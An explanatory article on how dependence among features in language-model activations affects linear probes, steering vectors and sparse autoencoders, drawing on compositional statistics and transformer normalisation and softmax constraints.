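# Statistical dependence among features in neural representations: what it means for probing and steering

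## What are features, probes and steering vectors, and where can features depend on each other?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a calculation whose numerical settings come from training on many examples. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is text split into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a prediction of the next token. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. Because this list has a fixed length, we can treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number.

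Researchers want to know which properties of a text a network's internal numbers encode. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as the text being in French or its writer being angry, with a strength that varies from case to case. Networks represent many features at once, and their strengths rarely vary independently. French text mentions Paris more often than Finnish text does, and an angry letter is less likely to be polite than a calm one. The common tools for reading or changing features mostly handle one at a time, so dependence between features can mislead the people using them.

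### Features as directions

Most of these tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a feature as a direction. When the feature grows stronger, the activation moves along one fixed vector, called the feature direction. Much of the hypothesis's appeal comes from an early finding about word vectors, that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though one vector represented gender.

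The hypothesis holds for some features and fails for others. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in the activations of two language models. They also show that the result can depend heavily on how a feature is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear methods told white stones from black with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the stones were classified as "mine" or "yours" instead. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity must specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. The linear model used below is an approximation whose fit depends on those choices.

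A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles, and a language model seems to need far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in the extra features by using overlapping directions, which causes little error as long as only a few features are active on any one input. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features whose directions form a regular pentagon in a plane. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the first direction gives 1.31. The extra 0.31, called interference, comes from the second feature, whose direction lies 72° away.

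In a wide layer the overlaps can be much smaller. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016 (the cosine is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles). Small overlaps add up when many features are active together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that the width a layer needs for a linear method to read every feature accurately grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the number stored. Crowding alone therefore seems a poor explanation for a cosine as large as 0.3 between two directions in a wide layer. Correlated training data are another possible source, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) finds that words that occur together get overlapping directions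 in small networks.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe reads a concept from an activation by multiplying each entry of the activation by a weight and adding up the results. The total is the probe score. Researchers usually fit the weights to examples that people have labelled as having or lacking the concept. The score estimates the strength of the feature but can differ from it, and much of what follows is about that difference.

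One simple way to get a probe's weights without fitting is to take the average activations on examples with the concept and subtract the average on examples without it. This difference of means can also serve as a steering vector, which researchers add to the activations while the network runs to change its behaviour. Adding a larger multiple of the vector should strengthen the effect.

A difference of means only estimates the feature direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, warn that other properties that happen to occur with the concept in the examples can contaminate this estimate. They built synthetic activations with a known feature direction and computed the ratio of the squared length of the difference of means to the spread of activations inside each group. This ratio correlated strongly with how well the estimated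 direction matched the true one (a rank correlation of 0.91), but had no measurable relation to the largest overlap between the underlying directions. In six real language models the ratio also predicted how strongly steering worked, although this is a correlation and a third factor may explain it.

Probes and differences of means require someone to name the concept first, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, trained to rebuild activations as sums of vectors from a large dictionary. A penalty or limit keeps all but a few dictionary entries at zero on any one input. Each entry, or latent, has weights that determine when it is active and a vector that it adds to the reconstruction. Latents often respond to something a person can recognise, but they are only candidates for features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test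 on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, where a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents met the training objective better than the best dictionary of two. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a large one can split a single feature across many latents.

### Covariance, correlation and independence

The covariance of two varying quantities X and Y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

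Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] E[Y]

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Because covariance depends on the units, one usually divides it by the square root of the product of the two variances to get the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

Two quantities are independent when knowing the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other's values. Independent quantities have zero correlation (whenever a correlation exists), but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. Suppose one feature measures how favourable a review is, from −1 to 1, with praise and blame equally common and equally strong. A second feature measures how opinionated the review is and equals the square of the first. Their correlation is zero, even though the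 first determines the second. Tests that measure only correlation miss this kind of dependence.

The word "orthogonal" has two meanings here. Vectors are orthogonal when they are at right angles. The statistics note *Orthogonal, Uncorrelated and Independent Random Variables* uses the word for random quantities whose product has an average of zero, which amounts to zero correlation when at least one of the quantities has an average of zero. Two features can have directions at right angles while their strengths are far from orthogonal in the statistical sense.

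### Five places where dependence can sit

If someone reports that a network's representations of anger and politeness "trade off", the report could refer to any of five things.

| Where the dependence sits | What it would mean for anger and politeness | How one would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Angry letters are polite less often than other letters | Label the letters and count; this needs no network |
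| The feature strengths inside the model | Over many inputs, the network's strength for anger runs high when its strength for politeness runs low | Only indirectly, by estimating both strengths from scores or latents |
| The angles between directions | The two feature directions have a negative cosine | Compare the two vectors, once one has estimated them |
| The probe scores | The anger score tends to fall as the politeness score rises | Run both probes over a set of inputs |
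| The effects of interventions | Adding the anger vector makes the output less polite | Steer, then score later activations or the output |

The data and the feature strengths can differ because a network may represent a property poorly or not at all. Unlike everything else in the table, angles are not statistics over inputs, because they are fixed once training ends. They do, however, affect the statistics of the scores.

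Studies often measure dependence, or some other fact about a feature, in one of these places and then draw a conclusion about another. Lee and colleagues find that papers regularly conflate two claims: that a linear probe can read a feature from the activations, and that the network uses the feature to produce its output. Probes can test the first claim, but testing the second requires an intervention. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment on single neurons (individual entries of a layer) that respond to French text. Removing one such neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a small model but by 0.2% in a model about a hundred times larger, so the larger model's neuron detected French well but contributed very little to its predictions.

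Lee and colleagues review work in which researchers reported that separable concepts, where one can change either concept without changing the other, have directions at right angles under a suitable measure of angle. Later researchers pointed out that in a space of many dimensions even random concepts have directions nearly at right angles, so the finding is weak evidence that the concepts can be changed separately. Shi and colleagues likewise grade claims about a feature on six levels because evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. A claim at the lowest level is only that some method predicts the feature better with the activation than without it. A claim at the highest level is that an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts how the network's internals and behaviour would change in cases not used to fit the explanation.

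### A linear model of activations and scores

A little algebra shows how these places connect. Write fᵢ for the strength of feature i and dᵢ for its direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis an activation x is the sum

x = Σ fᵢ dᵢ = D f

where D is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions and f is the list of strengths. Put the weights of the probes into the columns of a second matrix W. The list of probe scores is then

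s = Wᵀx = WᵀD f

Each entry of WᵀD gives the amount by which one probe's score rises when one feature's strength rises by 1. The entry for a probe and its own feature is the signal, and the entries for other features are interference. Since WᵀD is fixed while f varies, the covariances of the scores follow directly:

Cov(s) = WᵀD Cov(f) DᵀW

Cov(f) is the table of covariances between all pairs of features, with each feature's variance on the diagonal. Real activations also contain a remainder that the listed features don't explain. If that remainder is uncorrelated with the features, it adds the term Wᵀ Cov(remainder) W to the covariance of the scores, which can also make scores correlate.

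Take the simplest case, with no remainder and two independent features, each of variance 1. Their directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, and each probe is simply its feature's own direction. The scores are

s₁ = f₁ + 0.3 f₂ and s₂ = 0.3 f₁ + f₂

Each score has variance 1² + 0.3² = 1.09. Their covariance is 1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, because each feature contributes to both scores. The correlation between the scores is therefore 0.6 / 1.09, or about 0.55, even though the features are independent. In general, a cosine of c gives a correlation of 2c / (1 + c²), so when c is small, the correlation is nearly twice the cosine. A cosine of −0.3 would give a correlation of −0.55, which would look like a trade-off between the two concepts.

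Shi and colleagues work through an extreme version, in which two independent on-off features lie in opposite directions on a single line, so the activation is f₁ − f₂. If each direction is used as a probe, the two scores always add to zero, a case of the fixed sum defined in the next section. No linear probe can account for more than half the variance of either feature. Yet when each feature is rare, both are almost fully present in the activation. They can be read correctly from its sign except when both are on, which happens once in 10,000 cases if each is on 1% of the time. A poor score from a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is missing.

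When two feature directions have a cosine of 0.3, better probes remove the interference between their scores. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector along which a network represents a feature from the vector that best reads it. In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles, but each probe is at right angles to the other feature's direction and returns its own feature exactly. In the 0.3 case, the corresponding probe for the first feature is (d₁ − 0.3 d₂) / 0.91. With these probes, the scores equal the strengths and their correlation drops to zero, though the angle between the feature directions is unchanged. Interference between scores therefore depends on how much each probe overlaps with the other features' directions, not on how much those directions overlap with each other. Building these probes requires knowing the other feature's direction, and when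 features outnumber dimensions, no set of linear probes can cancel every overlap at once.

### Right angles with correlated features

Conversely, two features with orthogonal directions can still rise together on most inputs, or even on all of them. If each probe again equals its feature's direction, WᵀD is the identity matrix, so there is no interference and Cov(s) equals Cov(f). If the strengths correlate at 0.55, the scores do too.

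The two effects can also cancel. With a cosine of 0.3 and a feature correlation of −0.55, the overlap raises the correlation between the scores about as much as the negative feature correlation lowers it, so the scores are nearly uncorrelated.

| Cosine between directions | Correlation of features | Correlation of scores | Change in s₂ after adding d₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
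| 0.3 | −0.55 | 0 | 0.3 |

The scores alone don't distinguish the first row from the second, and they don't reveal the dependence in the third. The last column distinguishes the first two. Adding a steering vector v to an activation changes the score of probe w by w·v, whatever the covariance of the features, so in the second row one can increase the first feature without changing the second score, even though the two usually rise together. This holds at the layer where one adds the vector. Later layers apply non-linear calculations to the altered activation and may compute politeness partly from anger, so the effect on the network's output still has to be measured.

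## How does a loose trade-off differ from a fixed sum?

Two things could make a network's anger feature strong when its politeness feature is weak. Angry writers may tend to be less polite, with many exceptions, which is a loose trade-off. Or the strengths of the two features may belong to a set with a fixed sum, so that on every input, more of one leaves less for the others.

In a loose trade-off, two features are negatively correlated, but knowing the strength of one still leaves a range of possible values for the other. In a larger set, each feature can still take a range of values even if we know the strengths of all the others.

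A set of K features has a fixed sum if, on every input,

f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K = c

with the same number c each time. Any member then follows from the others by subtraction. If one member is higher by 1 on a second input than on the first, the others are lower by 1 in total, although the equation leaves open how they divide the fall. Since the units of a feature's strength are arbitrary, an exact sum with positive weights, such as 2f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = c, counts as well.

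Both definitions also apply to probe scores, but the scores can have a fixed sum even when the features don't. In the earlier case of two independent features on a single line, the scores always added to zero.

### What a fixed sum does to the covariances

The covariance of any quantity with a constant is zero. Applying this to one member and the total of its set gives

Cov(fᵢ, f₁ + … + f_K) = Cov(fᵢ, c) = 0

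The left side is the variance of fᵢ plus its covariances with all the other members. Moving the variance to the right leaves

Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ) = −Var(fᵢ)

With a fixed sum, the covariances of any member with all the others add up to minus its own variance. The statistician John Aitchison derived the same equation for the chemical make-up of rocks. In *The Statistical Analysis of Geochemical Compositions* (1984), he pointed out that at least one of these covariances must be negative, so the correlations can't range freely between −1 and 1.

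The equation restricts only the total of the covariances, so some pairs in a fixed sum can be uncorrelated or positively correlated. With three members, the third equals c − f₁ − f₂, and its variance is Var(f₁) + Var(f₂) + 2 Cov(f₁, f₂). The three variances therefore determine all three correlations. If the variances are 1, 1 and 2, the first two members are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of −0.71 with the third. If the variances are 1, 1 and 3, the first two have a correlation of +0.5.

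The same equation means that every row of the covariance matrix adds to zero. Multiplying the matrix by a vector of ones therefore gives the zero vector, so the vector of ones is an eigenvector (a vector that the matrix only scales) and its eigenvalue (the scaling factor) is zero. Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the variance of a weighted sum of the features, whose weights are the eigenvector's entries, scaled so that their squares add to one. A zero eigenvalue means that some weighted sum of the features never varies.

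Now suppose the members are interchangeable, so that all have the same variance v and every pair has the same covariance q. Each row then gives v + (K − 1)q = 0, and the correlation of any pair is

q / v = −1 / (K − 1)

| Members in the fixed sum | Correlation of each pair | Share of one member's variance that another explains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 100% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 11 | −0.1 | 1% |
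| 171 | −0.006 | 0.003% |

The constraint is equally exact in every row, but in a set of 171 it has almost no visible effect on any single pair. The sampling error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n for n independent inputs, so distinguishing −0.006 from zero with any confidence would take more than 100,000 inputs.

The same result can be found without probabilities. G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* considers three brothers of 5 ft 9, 5 ft 10 and 5 ft 11 and pairs each with each of the others, which gives six ordered pairs. The brothers' deviations from their average height are −1, 0 and 1 inches. Over the six pairs, the product of the deviations averages −1/3 and the variance is 2/3, so the correlation is −0.5. Any three heights that are not all equal would give the same correlation, because deviations from an average always add to zero. Centring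 a set of vectors creates a fixed sum for the same reason, as a later section on measurement explains.

### Why a single correlation cannot settle it

Suppose anger and politeness have a correlation of −0.5. In a loose trade-off, anger explains a quarter of the variance in politeness (the square of 0.5), and the rest is not linearly related to anger. Any two of three interchangeable features with a fixed sum also have a correlation of −0.5. If anger and politeness are two of these features, anger alone still explains only a quarter of the variance in politeness, but anger and the third feature together explain all of it.

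No statistic computed from two features alone can show whether they belong to a larger set with a fixed sum. For any two features in a loose trade-off, we can define a third quantity as c − f₁ − f₂, where c is a constant. The three then have a fixed sum, although nothing about the first two has changed. A fixed sum is therefore a finding about the network only if someone measured the third member separately, rather than defining it to make the sum constant.

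The correlations of all the pairs together are more informative than the correlation of one pair. If K features each have variance v and every pair has correlation r, their sum has variance Kv(1 + (K − 1)r). Since a variance can't be negative, r can't be lower than −1/(K − 1). For three features of equal variance, this limit is −0.5. If every pair has that correlation, the variance of the sum is zero, so the sum is fixed.

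### Tests on the whole set

The most direct test is to add up the feature strengths on each input and compute the variance of the total across inputs. This variance is zero for a fixed sum and equals the sum of the individual variances for uncorrelated features. A loose trade-off typically gives a value in between. In the table, every feature has variance 1 except in the last row.

| Set | Correlations of the pairs | Variance of the total | Smallest eigenvalue |
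|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, loose trade-off | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three features, loose trade-off | −0.3 each | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Three features, fixed sum | −0.5 each | 0 | 0 |
| Three features with variances 1, 1 and 2, fixed sum | 0, −0.71, −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

In large sets, the variance of the total distinguishes a loose trade-off from a fixed sum far better than any single pair of features does. If 171 features each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of −0.003, the total has a variance of about 84. If the correlation is −1/170, or about −0.006, the total has no variance. Those two correlations would be very hard to tell apart by looking at pairs. Real scores contain measurement noise, so even when the true sum is fixed, the measured total should vary by about as much as the noise alone would cause.

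Adding up the strengths reveals a fixed sum only if they are in the right units. If a researcher has rescaled each strength to have variance 1, a total that was constant may now vary, unless the variances were equal to begin with. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix avoids this problem because it is the lowest variance of any weighted sum whose squared weights add to one, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the weights.

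A zero eigenvalue doesn't always mean that features have a fixed sum. If two features are copies of each other, their difference never varies, which also produces a zero, but the weights then have opposite signs and the features rise together. Weights of the same sign on three or more features suggest a fixed sum. Having too few inputs also produces zeros. Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2022), in *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On*, note that when a dataset has fewer samples than variables, n samples span at most n − 1 dimensions. Fifty inputs scored for 171 concepts therefore give at least 122 zero eigenvalues, regardless of the network.

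Neither test shows whether the relation would hold on other data, so it helps to repeat them on a different set of inputs. Correlations depend heavily on the mix of inputs. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* shows that adding uncorrelated pairs with the same averages and spreads to a correlated sample multiplies the correlation by the original pairs' share of the combined sample. For example, if two features have a correlation of −0.5 across 1,000 inputs, adding 1,000 such uncorrelated inputs changes it to −0.25.

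A change of data can also alter the correlations among features that have an exact fixed sum. In the three-member example, raising the variance of the third feature from 1 to 3 moved the correlation between the first two from −0.5 to +0.5. The total should still stay constant. The most useful new inputs are ones that should break the sum if it comes only from the data, such as a passage in two languages when each original text was in only one. If the total stays constant on these inputs too, the network or the scoring method probably enforces it.

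### Cases in between

Many real sets of features obey some exact rule without having a fixed sum, or have a fixed sum only under certain conditions.

Consider on-off features for the language of a text. In a collection where every text is in English, French or Finnish and never in a mixture, exactly one feature is on each time, and the three always add to 1. These categories are mutually exclusive and exhaust the options, which makes a fixed sum. If features i and j are on in proportions pᵢ and pⱼ of the texts, their covariance is −pᵢpⱼ, because both are never on together, and their correlation is

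−√( pᵢpⱼ / ((1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)) )

For three equally common languages this is −0.5 again.

If the collection also contains languages that aren't listed, at most one of the listed features is on, and their sum is 0 or 1. The formula for the correlation still holds, so French and Finnish at a third each still correlate at −0.5, whether or not English is on the list. But French can now go from 0 to 1 without any listed feature falling. One listed feature must fall for another to rise only when the sum is already 1. Aitchison wrote the possible compositions of a rock both ways, as parts that add to at most one and as parts that add to exactly one. Including the remainder as a further part turns the first form into the second. For languages the extra part would be "none of these", and whether a network represents it is an empirical question.

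Rare features that exclude each other are easy to overlook. If two features are each on in 1% of inputs and never on together, their correlation is only −0.01. Counting how often they are on together would show the exclusion, given enough inputs, since independent features would both be on in about one input in 10,000.

A fixed sum of squares, f₁² + f₂² + … = c, is a different kind of exact constraint. It holds for the coordinates of a vector whose length never changes. The derivation above applies to the squares but not to the strengths themselves. If the strengths of two features are spread evenly around a circle, their correlation is zero and the covariance matrix has no zero eigenvalue, so both tests for a fixed sum miss the constraint. If the strengths can't be negative, only a quarter of the circle remains and the correlation is −0.92. Even then, raising one strength doesn't generally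 lower the other by the same amount. On a circle of radius 1, raising the first strength from 0 to 0.1 lowers the second by only 0.005, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers the second by 0.44. Normalisation steps inside networks impose roughly this kind of constraint, as the next section describes.

Some trade-offs exist between contexts but not within them. Suppose half the letters in a collection are complaints, with an average anger of 1 and an average politeness of −1, and the other half are thank-you notes, with the averages reversed. Within each half, anger and politeness each have variance 1 and are independent, so angrier complaints are no less polite than other complaints. The overall covariance is the average covariance within the halves, here 0, plus the covariance of the averages, here −1. Each feature has an overall variance of 2, so the correlation is again −0.5.

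Two features may also share a total that is constant within each context but differs between contexts. Suppose the total is 1 in half the inputs and 3 in the other half, and the first feature takes a random share of it, with all shares equally likely. The correlation is −1 within each half but only −0.25 overall, and the total varies across the pooled data. A test on only the pooled data would therefore show a weak, loose trade-off and miss the exact one within each context. It is worth computing the variance of the total separately for each identifiable context.

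### Percentages and spurious correlation

Statisticians have struggled with fixed sums for more than a century, mainly in data that consist of percentages or other parts of a whole. Karl Pearson gave the first warning in 1897, when he pointed out that two ratios with the same denominator can correlate even when the quantities behind them are unrelated, which he called "spurious correlation". Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits Pearson and Yule with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians have used since.

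*An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the size of the effect. For three uncorrelated quantities X₁, X₂ and X₃, the correlation of X₁/X₃ with X₂/X₃ is approximately

v₃² / √( (v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²) )

where v is a quantity's standard deviation (the square root of its variance) divided by its average. When the three values of v are equal, the result is 0.5. The textbook's illustration uses three bones of the skeleton. If one sorts the measurements into groups of three at random and divides two by the third, the resulting ratios will still correlate at close to 0.5. A long third bone makes both ratios small and a short one makes both large.

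Dividing by the total has the opposite effect. If the three quantities are positive, independent and have the same distribution, their shares Xᵢ/(X₁ + X₂ + X₃) have a fixed sum of 1, and every pair of shares has a correlation of exactly −0.5. The same unrelated measurements can therefore give correlations of about +0.5 or −0.5, depending only on the divisor.

The second problem affected geologists most, because they report the chemistry of rocks in percentages. They call such data "closed" and call dividing by the total "closure". According to the newsletter EXPLORE (2017), Felix Chayes, a petrologist at the Carnegie Institution's Geophysical Laboratory, was the first geoscientist to study the problem systematically, in 1960. Young and colleagues describe the mineral amphibole as a mixture of three components, so when the fractions of two increase, the third must decrease by definition. A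 geologist who didn't know this might look for a chemical process behind the decrease.

Chayes wanted to separate such effects from real ones. In 1966 he and William Kruskal proposed a test of whether a set of percentages could have come from independent amounts. Independent amounts give correlated percentages, so zero is the wrong baseline. For eleven interchangeable parts the baseline correlation would be −0.1, and for unequal parts it differs from pair to pair. Kork analysed the equations behind the test in *Examination of the Chayes-Kruskal procedure for testing correlations between proportions* (1977) and concluded that identifying which of the original amounts correlate is essentially impossible, even with many variables and a large sample. Aitchison thought the problem could not be solved even in principle, because many different sets of amounts produce the same percentages. *Not "Just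 A Petrographer"* (2007), a biography of Chayes, acknowledges that his solutions were never wholly successful.

The choice of which parts to include can even reverse a correlation. Greenacre and colleagues use a survey of 6,799 soil samples from Northern Ireland, in which the shares of 52 chemical elements add to 1. Across the samples, lanthanum and yttrium have a correlation of 0.479. If one keeps only the nine rare earth elements and rescales them to add to 1, the correlation becomes −0.344. Both numbers are calculated correctly, but each depends on which other elements are included. The correlation between two concepts' scores could likewise reverse if a researcher rescaled the scores to add to 1 over a short list of concepts instead of a long one.

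### What log-ratios recover

Aitchison's solution starts from something that closure leaves intact. Dividing all parts by the same total doesn't change the ratio of any part to another, and neither does dropping other parts from the list. The ratio of lanthanum to yttrium in a sample is the same in both analyses. He therefore proposed to study the logarithms of ratios,

log(xᵢ / xⱼ) = log xᵢ − log xⱼ

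where x₁, x₂ and so on are the parts. The logarithm turns ratios into differences, whose variances and covariances are easier to work with. One common version divides every part by a single reference part. This turns K parts into K − 1 numbers that can take any values, with no constraint between them, and standard statistical methods then apply.

Suppose three parts measure 2, 4 and 10 in one sample, and their shares in a second sample are 2/9, 2/9 and 5/9. The log-ratios show that the second and third parts are still in the proportion 4 to 10, while the first has doubled relative to both. The raw shares would be misleading, because the second part's share falls from 25% to 22% and the third's from 62.5% to 56%, which suggests that all three parts changed relative to one another.

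However, the log-ratios can't show how the amounts changed. The second sample could contain 4, 4 and 10, in which case the first part doubled, or 2, 2 and 5, in which case the other two halved. Multiplying every amount in a sample by the same number changes neither the shares nor their ratios, and this number can differ from one sample to the next. Closure discards the total, so recovering the amounts requires a separate measurement of the total or of at least one amount.

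For the same reason, a correlation between log-ratios does not show that the amounts themselves are correlated. If the logarithms of three amounts are independent with equal variance, log(x₁/x₃) and log(x₂/x₃) correlate at 0.5 because they share a denominator, as in Pearson's ratios. A second version, the centred log-ratio, avoids choosing a reference part by dividing each part by the geometric mean of all of them. But as Greenacre and colleagues note, the K resulting numbers add to zero. This is another fixed sum, so the derivation at the start of this section applies to the new numbers in full.

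Log-ratios also need every part to be positive, because zero has no logarithm, and this is a practical problem in most fields. The Northern Irish data contain 3,883 zeros, about 1.1% of all values, where an element fell below the detection limit. Greenacre and colleagues replaced each zero with two thirds of the smallest positive value for that element. They consider this reasonable for amounts too small to detect but not for a part that is truly absent. Coenders and colleagues, reviewing the influence of Aitchison's work, also stress that the right treatment depends on why the zero occurred.

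Specialists disagree about how strictly to apply this. In 1984 Aitchison urged editors to reject papers that used standard methods on compositions. Greenacre and colleagues argue that when a dataset has hundreds or thousands of parts, including or dropping a few of them often causes negligible distortion, and that simpler transformations that allow zeros are then good enough. EXPLORE states that the problem remains regardless of the number of parts. The formula −1/(K − 1) partly reconciles the two views, because the constraint always holds but its effect on a typical pair shrinks as the set grows. The exception is a set in which a few parts have most of the variance. A dominant part's covariances with the others must still add to minus its own large variance, so some of its correlations can remain strongly negative however many parts there are.

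Of the quantities researchers read from a language model, next-token probabilities suit log-ratios best because they are positive and add to 1. The softmax function, explained in the next section, ensures both. Sparse autoencoder latents are a poor fit because most are zero on any one input, and a zero means the latent is inactive rather than too weak to detect. Probe scores can be negative, and scores centred to add to zero must include a negative one unless all are zero. Log-ratios can't be used on these scores, but the tests on the total and the smallest eigenvalue still work.

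## What inside a network holds a sum fixed?

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running activation for each token, called the residual stream, which passes through all the layers. Attention and MLP blocks alternate, and each takes this stream as input and adds its output to it. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, while an MLP block works on one token at a time.

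Attention weights, output probabilities and the normalisation before each block all satisfy an exact constraint on every input, whatever the training data. None of these constraints alone makes the strengths of features such as anger and politeness add to a constant, but each can make features compete under some conditions. Features can also have a fixed sum because of what they represent, for example the probabilities of all the possible answers to one question.

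### Attention weights

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a relevance number zᵢ for the current token and each earlier one, and converts these numbers into weights with the softmax function:

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights add to 1. The head's output is the weighted average a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is a vector the head computes from token i.

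An attention head's weights have a fixed sum, so the head can't give more weight to one token without giving less to the others. The total length of the contributions aᵢvᵢ can still change, because the vectors vᵢ differ in length. If v₁ has length 1 and v₂ has length 10, moving 0.1 of the weight from the first token to the second shortens the first contribution by 0.1 and lengthens the second by 1.

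Heads can also put weight on a token that contributes almost nothing. In many trained models this is the first token of the text, whose vector is often very short. Suppose two informative tokens have weights of 0.1 each and the first token has the remaining 0.8. If the weights change to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, both informative contributions quadruple and no other contribution falls noticeably. The informative tokens' weights only have to add to at most 1.

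The constraint does limit the output in one way. The output is an average, so any linear probe's score on it must lie between the probe's lowest and highest scores on the individual vectors. In a special case, feature strengths also have a fixed sum. If every token's vector carries exactly one of the features English, French and Finnish, always at strength 1, the strengths in the output are the shares of attention that each language receives, and they add to 1. But this total is fixed only within one head at one token. Each head's weights add to 1 separately, so one head can shift weight towards angry words while another shifts it towards polite ones.

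### Output probabilities

After the last layer, the model compares the activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called an unembedding vector. The dot product of the two is the token's logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, write this as

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

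where λ(x) is the activation for text x, γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. They note that subtracting the same vector from every γ leaves the probabilities unchanged. The subtraction lowers all the logits by the same number, and the division cancels it.

The probabilities have a fixed sum, but the logits they are computed from do not. Logits of 1, 2 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 11, 12 and 13. If the logits of an angry word and a polite word both rise, the probability of one can still fall because the other's logit rose more.

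Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising the first token's logit by 0.69 doubles its exponential, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.2 and 0.13. The second and third tokens each lose a third of their probability, so their ratio stays the same. For a small change, the probability of token i falls at a rate of pᵢpⱼ as the logit of token j rises. This rate equals the size of the covariance between two mutually exclusive on-off features with those probabilities, so the effect is much larger between likely tokens than between rare ones. If two tokens have a probability of 1% each, raising one logit by 1 lowers the other token's probability only to 0.98%.

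Concepts are less constrained than single tokens. Many words can express anger and many others politeness, and both groups can become more likely if neutral words become less likely. The sum also covers only the next token, so it doesn't prevent a letter from being angry in one sentence and polite in the next.

### Normalisation before each block

Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each block reads it. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 use a method called RMSNorm, which divides an activation of d entries by the square root of their average square:

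x̂ = x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The squares of the new entries always add up to d, so every normalised activation lies on a sphere of radius √d. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, as *Angular Steering* (2025) describes.

This is the fixed sum of squares from the previous section. It applies to the input to the next block, while the residual stream itself can still change length. According to *Angular Steering*, that length tends to grow from layer to layer. The squared feature strengths also have a fixed sum only if the feature directions are at right angles to each other, have length 1 and together account for the whole activation. If the directions overlap, activations of the same length can have different sums of squared feature strengths.

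An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries from each entry, so the entries add to zero before the gains are applied. This fixes the sum of the entries rather than the sum of the features. With 4,096 interchangeable entries, it gives any two of them a correlation of only about −0.0002.

Normalisation matters more when someone steers the model. Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector v that is at right angles to the activation x and half as long. The new vector is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.118 times as long as x. RMSNorm rescales it to the standard length, so the next block receives the original activation at 1/1.118, or 89%, of its former size. The score of any probe at right angles to v also falls to 89% of its earlier value, even if the probe's concept is unrelated to the steered one. The gains don't change this percentage, because they are the same with and without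 steering.

| Length of v relative to x | Length of x + v relative to x | Size at which the next block reads x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 99.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 89% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 71% |

Researchers do use steering strengths in this range. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, measured as a fraction of the activation's own length because that length varies so much between layers and models.

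The percentage depends on the angle between v and x. If v is half as long as x and has a cosine of −0.5 with it, the sum is shorter than x, and every component at right angles to v reaches the next block at 115% of its former size. Steering can therefore strengthen unrelated features as well as weaken them.

Unlike the trade-off in a fixed sum, this kind of shrinkage multiplies all the unrelated scores by the same factor, so their ratios don't change, a score of zero stays at zero, and a negative score rises towards zero. A feature can't fall from strong to absent this way unless the steering vector is very large.

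The effect can persist beyond the next block. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) points out that an added vector reaches the output through the residual stream, so later blocks also read an activation that contains it. How much they shrink the rest of that activation depends on what the blocks in between have added. If v still had half the length of the rest at the final normalisation, and favoured neither of two tokens, their logits would shrink to 89% of their values without v, and odds of 10 to 1 between them would fall to about 7.8 to 1.

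Steering experiments support this calculation only indirectly. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares six steering methods, some of which keep the activation's length fixed. Under strong steering, allowing a modest increase in length lowered perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by up to a factor of 1.8, with little change in the steering effect. The paper suggests that strengthening a concept while keeping the length fixed leaves less room for other information.

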